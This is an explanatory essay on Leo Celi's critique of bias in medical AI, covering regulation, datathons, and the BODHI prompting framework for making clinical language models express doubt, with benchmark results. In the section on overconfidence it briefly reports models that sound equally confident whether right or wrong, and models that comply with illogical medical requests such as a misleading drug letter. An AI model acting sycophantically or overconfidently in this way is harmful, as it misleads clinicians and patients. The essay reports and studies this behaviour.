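Researchers also do not yet fully follow the checklist. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied it to studies of kidney medicine and found that descriptions of the data were often incomplete and that few studies addressed fairness. Many of those studies probably predate the checklist. That excuse is weaker for the eight chatbot studies reviewed in *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026). Only one cited a reporting guideline for language models,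 and none published its prompts in full.

### Changing who produces medical knowledge

Celi regards the medical literature that models learn from as the deeper problem, and better reporting does not fix it. In the talk *Big Data, Big Bias, Bad AI*, he says we need to "fix the medical knowledge system that feeds large language models". Funders decide which questions get money, researchers decide which patients to study, and the results become the text that models learn from. Celi therefore wants a more diverse group of people to fund and carry out research, and he says professional societies must change too. He calls it misguided to expect AI to remake medicine while the institutions behind medicine's old problems stay in place.

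In *Big Data, Big Bias, Bad AI* (2023), the abstract for a talk of the same title, Celi explains why he thinks engineers can't find the bias alone. Some patients never enter a database. Staff measure some patients more often than others for reasons unrelated to their illness, and some instruments work better on some bodies. An engineer who sees gaps in one group's blood results may need a nurse to explain them. In MIT News' *Joining the battle against health care bias*, Celi also said that record vendors, device makers and drug companies need more investigators from underrepresented groups.

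Celi tries to bring such people together at datathons, workshops where clinicians, data scientists, social scientists and patients work on a health dataset. MIT Critical Data, a consortium led by his laboratory, has run them since 2014, and the CITI Program credits his team with more than 50 in 25 countries. Before anyone builds a model, the participants discuss whether the data capture everything that drives the outcome they want to predict, and which patients are missing. "We make them question the dataset," Celi said in MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI*. He also encourages the hosts to use local data. He told Trafton that hosts often resist because they know they will discover how bad their data is, but that otherwise they will keep collecting it badly.

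He wants participants to learn about data provenance, meaning how a dataset came about, including whom it covers, who recorded them, with what instruments and for what purpose. He thinks at least half of any course on medical AI should be about understanding the data. When his group reviewed 11 such courses, five had a section on bias in datasets and only two discussed it in any depth. On a GBH panel in May 2026, he said that the people developing AI models "have no clue about the data provenance" in healthcare, according to MIT News' *Clip GBH Curiosity Desk AI in Medicine*. Eleven courses are too few to support such a broad claim, but they suggest that students can easily finish their training without encountering the subject.

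Celi's questions are easier to answer for a hospital database than for a language model. Someone at Beth Israel Deaconess can say which monitors supplied MIMIC's data and which patients reached intensive care. Nobody can trace billions of web pages in that way, and a hospital that buys access to a closed model can't see which pages the developer used. Much of the checking that people can do on a database's sources therefore has to be done by testing the language model's answers.

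There is also little evidence that diverse teams build fairer models. Celi told Trafton that critical thinking can't be taught in a room full of chief executives or a room full of doctors, but that with the right mix of people "it just happens". His evidence is what he has seen at datathons and blog posts by participants who say that their world has changed. To test the claim properly, researchers could give the same data to mixed teams and single-profession teams, then compare how well their models work for different groups of patients. *Health Equity in the Era of Large Language Models* (Tierney, Reed and colleagues, 2025) summarises eight regulations and guidelines that all call for diverse development teams, but their agreement doesn't show that such teams build fairer models.

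The evidence is stronger for having a diverse group of people check a model. On one question set in the study by Pfohl and colleagues, health equity experts saw bias far more often than doctors did, though most people in both groups missed the error about skin thickness.

### What regulators require

Celi has personally criticised the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices. He told Trafton that it requires only proof that a device works on healthy subjects, although hospitals then use the device on patients such as an 80-year-old woman with heart failure. He has also co-authored two papers relevant to regulation. *Ethics of large language models in medicine and medical research*, by Li, Moon and colleagues (2023), lists him fourth of six authors. *The illusion of safety*, by Abulibdeh, Celi and Sejdić (2025), is about the FDA's treatment of medical AI in general.

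Abulibdeh and colleagues want the FDA to make companies monitor their products after approval, and to revisit the approval if performance slips. Developers would have to disclose what is in their training data and how they built the model, and each product would have to be tested on different demographic groups. Manufacturers, health workers and patients would help write the rules, and particular effort would go into hearing from the groups AI is most likely to harm. Abulibdeh and colleagues also suggest that supervised students could do some of the monitoring in hospitals, which is cheap, though they concede that students vary in skill and soon leave.

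One of their concerns is that AI products can change after approval. Under a plan the FDA drafted in 2023, a developer can describe future changes in advance and then make them without seeking approval each time. This saves time but relies on good monitoring, and the paper calls monitoring inconsistent and underdeveloped.

Their other concern matters more for language models. Under the FDA guidance they describe, software that advises clinicians may be exempt from regulation as a medical device if the clinician can independently assess its recommendations. A chatbot that explains its reasoning could plausibly qualify. But Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that many clinicians lack the time or expertise to assess the recommendations, so the exemption may depend on a check that nobody does.

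FDA approval guarantees less than patients might assume. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found no reported bias assessment for 631 devices, or 91.3% of those examined, and no reported safety assessment for 71.8%. Some manufacturers may have done these assessments without reporting them. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) cites a review in which only half the devices had a publicly reported study of clinical performance. These figures cover AI devices of every kind, and radiology has more of them than any other specialty, so the figures are better evidence about the FDA's practices than about language models.

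The European Union now has some of the power that GPT-4's reviewers lacked. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to a model regardless of how people use it, so exercising them would not settle whether a particular hospital should let the model advise on treatment.

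A regulator could also let physicians reduce their oversight in stages. If an AI issued prescriptions without a doctor's visit, for example, a physician might approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

This arrangement should catch common errors quickly, but errors that affect a small group could take longer to find. Suppose the AI prescribes wrongly 5% of the time for a group that makes up one in ten patients. The first 100 patients would include about ten from this group, and there is a 60% chance that the AI would prescribe correctly for all ten. The first 500 would include about 50, and the chance of seeing no error falls to 8%. The later reviews therefore matter at least as much as the stricter early checks, and a small weekly sample could easily miss such a problem.

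### The cost of waiting

Strict conditions also disadvantage patients who have little access to good care, like those in the Johannesburg study. Some of the people the rules are meant to protect may not want to wait for the models. Tierney and colleagues mention early evidence that some Black patients see AI as a possible check on their clinicians' prejudice.

In the March 2026 interview with MIT News, Celi said that "we cannot stop or even delay the development of AI" and that people must be more deliberate about how they do it. He gave no argument for the first claim, which seems to conflict with his 2023 statement that data bias had to be dealt with first. The two are easier to reconcile if his conditions apply to using a model on patients, since a regulator can refuse to approve a product while its developer keeps improving it.

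Most of what Celi asks for need not delay care. Companies can disclose their data and universities can teach students about provenance while hospitals keep using their current models. Repairing the whole medical knowledge system would take decades, so it makes sense as a long-term aim but not as a condition of use.

Testing across demographic groups is harder to arrange, because it takes time and needs records from patients whom medical databases tend to leave out. If regulators require it without paying for those records, developers may seek approval only for the populations they already know well. Gallifant and colleagues recognise part of this problem in the TRIPOD-LLM paper, which calls for investment in testing beyond large academic centres. A staged release would get a model to patients sooner, but physicians would have to check its early decisions, and the clinics that would gain most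 from the model have the fewest physicians to spare.

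## Can a medical model be made to admit doubt?

Developers can get a language model to express doubt quite easily, but getting it to express doubt about the answers that warrant it is harder. Nobody has yet shown that the method Celi's group proposes achieves this or helps patients.

In 2023 Celi mentioned that models don't indicate how uncertain their answers are. By March 2026 he was making this a separate warning, because a model that sounds certain can lead a doctor into a mistake. He told MIT News that people now use AI "as an oracle" but could use it "as a coach". His commentary "Teaching Machines to Doubt" was published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, and he gave a lecture with the same title that November. According to the conference listing, AIMed's *Teaching machines to doubt* (2025), the aim is for AI to detect when its predictions are less reliable and alert the clinician.

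Celi returned to the subject in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in May 2026, with Andrea Sikora and Raja-Elie Abdulnour. Monnerat, in *Can AI Say “I Don’t Know” in Clinical Medicine?*, summarises their advice that "I don't know" may be the correct output and that hospitals should decide who reviews the cases a model flags, and how fast.

The warning is partly about automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even against their own judgment. This bias does most harm when the machine is badly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right. A well-calibrated model that is 80% sure of each of 100 diagnoses gets about 80 of them right. The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI* reports that in recent tests even accurate models sounded almost equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

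Models can also be sycophantic, complying with requests they should reject. The newsletter iccn describes a test in which researchers at Mass General Brigham asked models to write a letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and to take the generic version instead. The two are the same drug, so the request makes no sense, and a model that has this information should point that out. Some models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, according to The Brighter Side of News.

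### Do intensive-care doctors defer to AI?

MIT News reports that intensive-care physicians defer to AI they perceive as reliable even when their own intuition disagrees. Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues (2026) say much the same in *Beyond overconfidence*. Celi is one of the paper's 14 authors. They cite a 2012 review of automation bias and a viewpoint article in *JAMA*, neither of which is an original experiment with intensive-care doctors.

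*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with more encouraging results. The researchers first checked an AI system against the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its recommendations were better than the original doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians six complex decisions, along with the system's advice. Physicians who saw a simple recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI.

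These doctors often overruled bad advice, but they still missed the best treatment in 44% of decisions, and deference may explain some of those misses. By contrast, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* describes a randomised study in which clinicians made less accurate diagnoses after seeing advice from a systematically biased model, and explanations of the model's reasoning did not fully protect them. Automation bias is real, but it is too strong to say that intensive-care doctors generally defer to AI.

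### How BODHI works

Celi's group calls its remedy BODHI, for Bridging, Open, Discerning, Humble, Inquiring. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues set out the theory in *PLOS Digital Health* in January 2026, without any experimental data. They open with an imaginary system called HECTOR, which estimates for a junior doctor that a 78-year-old has a 72% chance of fluid in the lungs, plus or minus 11 points. When the doctor disagrees, its response cites a worrying patch on the X-ray and includes the caveat that it was trained mostly on younger patients.

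They want such a system to have the curiosity to look for more information when a case is unusual, and the humility to hand the decision to a person when a mistake could be fatal or irreversible, even if the case looks straightforward. If a case is unusual and dangerous, the system should do both.

A second paper, published in *BMJ Health & Care Informatics* in March 2026 with Celi as senior author, turned the theory into something the group could test. In it, the letters of BODHI stand for Balanced, Open-minded, Diagnostic, Humble and Inquisitive. According to MIT News, the framework's first component is the Epistemic Virtue Score, developed by Janan Arslan and Kurt Benke of the University of Melbourne. It checks whether the model's confidence is reasonable given how uncertain and complex the case is. If the model is more confident than the evidence supports, the system can flag the mismatch,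 ask for a particular test or piece of history, or recommend a specialist.

The version the group tested needs no retraining. It works by prompting, as The Brighter Side of News explains:

1. Before answering, the model classifies the task, estimates its own uncertainty, lists missing information, writes one or two clarifying questions and notes any danger signs that call for escalation.
2. A grid called the Virtue Activation Matrix selects one of four responses, depending on how confident the model is and how complex the case is.
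3. The model writes its answer to the clinician in line with that response.

MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework* names the four responses:

| | Simple case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| **Model is confident** | Proceed and monitor | Stay watchful and consider alternatives |
| **Model is unsure** | Clarify and review | Escalate to a human expert and reframe the problem |

A hypothetical 30-year-old woman says it stings when she urinates. If she is otherwise well and not pregnant, the case is simple, and the model can confidently suggest a bladder infection and list the symptoms that should bring her back. If nobody has recorded whether she is pregnant, the case is still simple, but the model should be less confident about what to prescribe, so it prompts for that information.

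Now suppose she has a transplanted kidney and a urine test that clearly shows infection. The model can state the diagnosis confidently, but it should also mention other possibilities and advise close monitoring. If instead the test shows no infection but she has a fever and confusion, the model should report that it cannot explain her illness and that she needs to see a specialist immediately.

The scheme's obvious weakness is that it relies on the model's estimates of its own uncertainty, and bad estimates are the problem BODHI is meant to solve. If the model underestimates its uncertainty about the transplant patient, it will put her in the wrong box, and the rest of the procedure will follow from that mistake.

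The tested version of the grid also replaced stakes with the model's confidence. In the January paper, the grid crossed complexity with stakes, so a dangerous case went to a human however easy it looked. In the tested version, a textbook heart attack could be assigned to "proceed and monitor" if the model's confidence was high. The search for danger signs in the first step should catch many such cases, but it relies on the same model to detect them.

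### The test on HealthBench Hard

HealthBench Hard is OpenAI's set of 1,000 difficult health conversations, each with a rubric listing what a good response should include or avoid. In the March paper, Arslan and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models on 200 of these conversations, with and without BODHI, and repeated the test with five random seeds. In the table, context-seeking is the share of responses that asked a clarifying question.

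| | GPT-4.1 mini alone | With BODHI | GPT-4o mini alone | With BODHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-seeking | 7.8% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 73.5% |
| Overall score | 2.5% | 19.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |

Scores for communication quality fell by about 12 percentage points in both models.

The group also reports enormous effect sizes. Cohen's d divides a change by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.8 large. Arslan and colleagues report 11.56 for the 16.6-point gain in GPT-4.1 mini's overall score, which implies a standard deviation of only 1.4 points. Scores on individual conversations almost certainly vary much more than that, so the figure probably reflects variation between the averages of the five runs. It would then mean that the gain is repeatable, but not necessarily huge for any given patient.

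The final scores are low, too. OpenAI reports HealthBench Hard scores of 31.6% for o3 and 46.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning, both without BODHI. Those scores come from a different run, so the comparison is rough, but a hospital would probably have gained more by switching to a better model than by adding BODHI to GPT-4.1 mini. It could also do both, but the published test doesn't show whether BODHI would improve a strong model.

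### Calibration or a new habit?

The first prompt includes an instruction to write one or two clarifying questions for every case, so it is unsurprising that nearly every response from GPT-4.1 mini contained one.

MIT Critical Data replies, in effect, that these models should ask questions "nearly always". That may be true of HealthBench Hard. If almost all of the 200 conversations lacked something important, 97.3% is close to the right rate. But calibration also means not asking when nothing important is missing, and the reported figures don't show whether BODHI can do that. Suppose 50 of 100 ordinary patients have already given all the relevant facts. A model that questions 97 of the 100 asks at least 47 people unnecessary questions. This is a nuisance in a routine clinic and could be dangerous in an emergency.

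Other researchers have built tests that catch this. Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3* describes a benchmark on which a warning counts only if the model names a plausible danger, and a model that flags every patient in the same way scores zero. BODHI's effect on scores in such a test would be far more informative than a high rate of questions.

In fairness to Celi's group, HealthBench Hard does not seem to reward just any question. GPT-4o mini went from never asking questions to asking them in almost three-quarters of cases, but its overall score barely changed. Either GPT-4.1 mini asked better questions, or something else in its answers must have improved.

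The group regards the drop in communication quality as an expected downside of caution, and suggests that the benchmark may penalise behaviour that makes AI safer. This is plausible, since a hedged answer reads less smoothly than a confident one. But if the rubric's communication scores are inaccurate, its overall score may be too, and that score is the group's main evidence that BODHI improves care. Researchers need to ask doctors whether they understood the answers.

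There is even less evidence on sycophancy. MIT Critical Data lists BODHI's sycophancy detection as validated, but the figures on its page are for questions, hedging and overall quality.

### How far can prompting go?

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, doubt that prompts can fix overconfidence. They replaced the correct answers to multiple-choice medical questions with "None of the Above". A careful model should rule out the other answers and choose "None of the Above". They tested 17 models this way on two sets of exam-style questions and a set of complex real cases from *JAMA*.

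Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the *JAMA* cases with three wrong answers and the option "None of the Above". It chose "None of the Above" about half the time and a wrong answer the other half. When they reworded that option as "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose it in only 25% of cases, and when they reworded it as "I need assistance", in 20%. When they offered both "None of the Above" and "I don't know", GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

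Guo and colleagues call the gap between a model's ability to find a correct answer and its ability to reject wrong ones the "humility deficit". The gap generally grew with model size, because larger models were much better at finding the correct answer but not much better at recognizing when none was offered. Asking models to reason step by step narrowed the gap a little. Guo and colleagues suspect the cause is training on human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people find helpful, and they conclude that prompt engineering can't easily fix the problem.

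That conclusion goes a little beyond their evidence. They varied the instructions in preliminary tests but did not try a two-step procedure like BODHI, and a multiple-choice question doesn't let a model ask for more information. The brand-name drug test is evidence against the conclusion, since iccn reports that adding two sentences to the prompt fixed most of the problem. It may be easier to stop a model from agreeing to nonsense it can recognise than to make it detect gaps in its knowledge.

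In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested how a prompt for humility affects agents, which are models that search the web and use other tools over many steps. The agents answered general research questions rather than medical ones. The prompt was a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. With the instruction, the share of GPT-5's wrong answers that admitted uncertainty rose from 1.6% to 60.7% on one set of questions, while its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. Most other combinations of agent and question set showed the same trade-off, although Sun and colleagues did not test whether the changes were statistically significant.

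The instruction could be worth using even though it lowered accuracy. If the accuracy score is the share of correct answers, GPT-5 originally gave about 69 wrong answers without a warning for every 100 questions. With the instruction, it gave about 30, along with seven fewer correct answers. However, Sun's measure counts only doubts about wrong answers. If GPT-5 also started doubting most of its correct answers, its warnings would be much less useful, and doctors would learn to ignore them.

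Training may work better than prompting. *The value of doubt* (Sui, Rosen and colleagues, 2026) describes ConfiDx, a model that Zhou and colleagues trained to recognise cases with too little information for a firm diagnosis. The University of Minnesota, where Zhou's team works, says that ConfiDx beat existing models at both diagnosis and recognising uncertainty. If that result holds elsewhere, models can be trained to recognise uncertainty without losing accuracy. But BODHI's main practical advantage is that a hospital can add a prompt to a closed commercial model more easily than it can retrain one.

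### Would doctors and patients benefit?

No clinical trial of BODHI appears to have reported results. In March 2026 Celi's team was still building it into systems based on MIMIC and introducing it to clinicians at Beth Israel Lahey Health, according to MIT News. The broader idea is also unproven. *Clinical Reasoning, Pathophysiology, and Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* recommends using language models to raise questions that challenge an intensive-care team, but says nobody has shown that this reduces diagnostic errors.

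In Sivaraman's experiment, physicians who received less prescriptive advice, which left more of the reasoning to them, chose the best treatment in 42.9% of decisions. Those who got a plain recommendation did so in 56.3%, a significant difference. This counts against assuming that doctors think better when a machine gives less direction, although less prescriptive advice is not the same as a statement of doubt.

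Patients who use chatbots on their own might have more to gain. UCSF CODEX's *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants* discusses a randomised study in which members of the public gave models incomplete information. A model that asks questions could help fill those gaps. But the participants also failed to act on some correct advice, and more hedging might make them less likely to act on it.

Researchers could test BODHI on doctors without putting patients at risk. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, intensive-care physicians examined a mannequin and read the patient's data, and an experimenter playing the nurse asked them for a prescription. An AI gave them recommendations, some safe and some unsafe. A similar study could compare a confident model with a BODHI version of it, and count how often doctors follow unsafe advice and how often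 they reject safe advice.

### Doubt and biased data

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues say that BODHI addresses failures that include biased training data. It could help with one kind of bias, the underrepresentation of some groups of patients. A model trained on few elderly patients may be able to detect that a 78-year-old is unlike the patients in its training data, as HECTOR does, and warn the doctor.

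Encouraging a model to admit doubt is much less likely to help when the data are plentiful and wrong. The pulse oximeter's errors in people of colour look like ordinary readings, so nothing in them would lead a model to express doubt. The same goes for a medical myth that appears in many documents. Asking the model to reflect on its answer won't supply the missing fact.

Good calibration can hide bias. Suppose a model is 80% confident in its diagnoses for 100 patients and gets 80 right. Its calibration would look perfect even if it were right for 85% of the 90 patients in the majority and only 35% of the ten in a minority.

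Celi seems to recognise that biased data needs its own remedies. In slides for a talk also titled *Teaching Machines to Doubt*, he responds to bias in large-scale biological research with standard ways of collecting data, documentation of every processing decision, fairer infrastructure and rigorous validation. CancerConnect, summarising his *New England Journal* article, suggests that health systems could compare how often an AI expresses uncertainty with its accuracy and with patient outcomes. They would have to do this separately for each patient group to find a gap like the one above.
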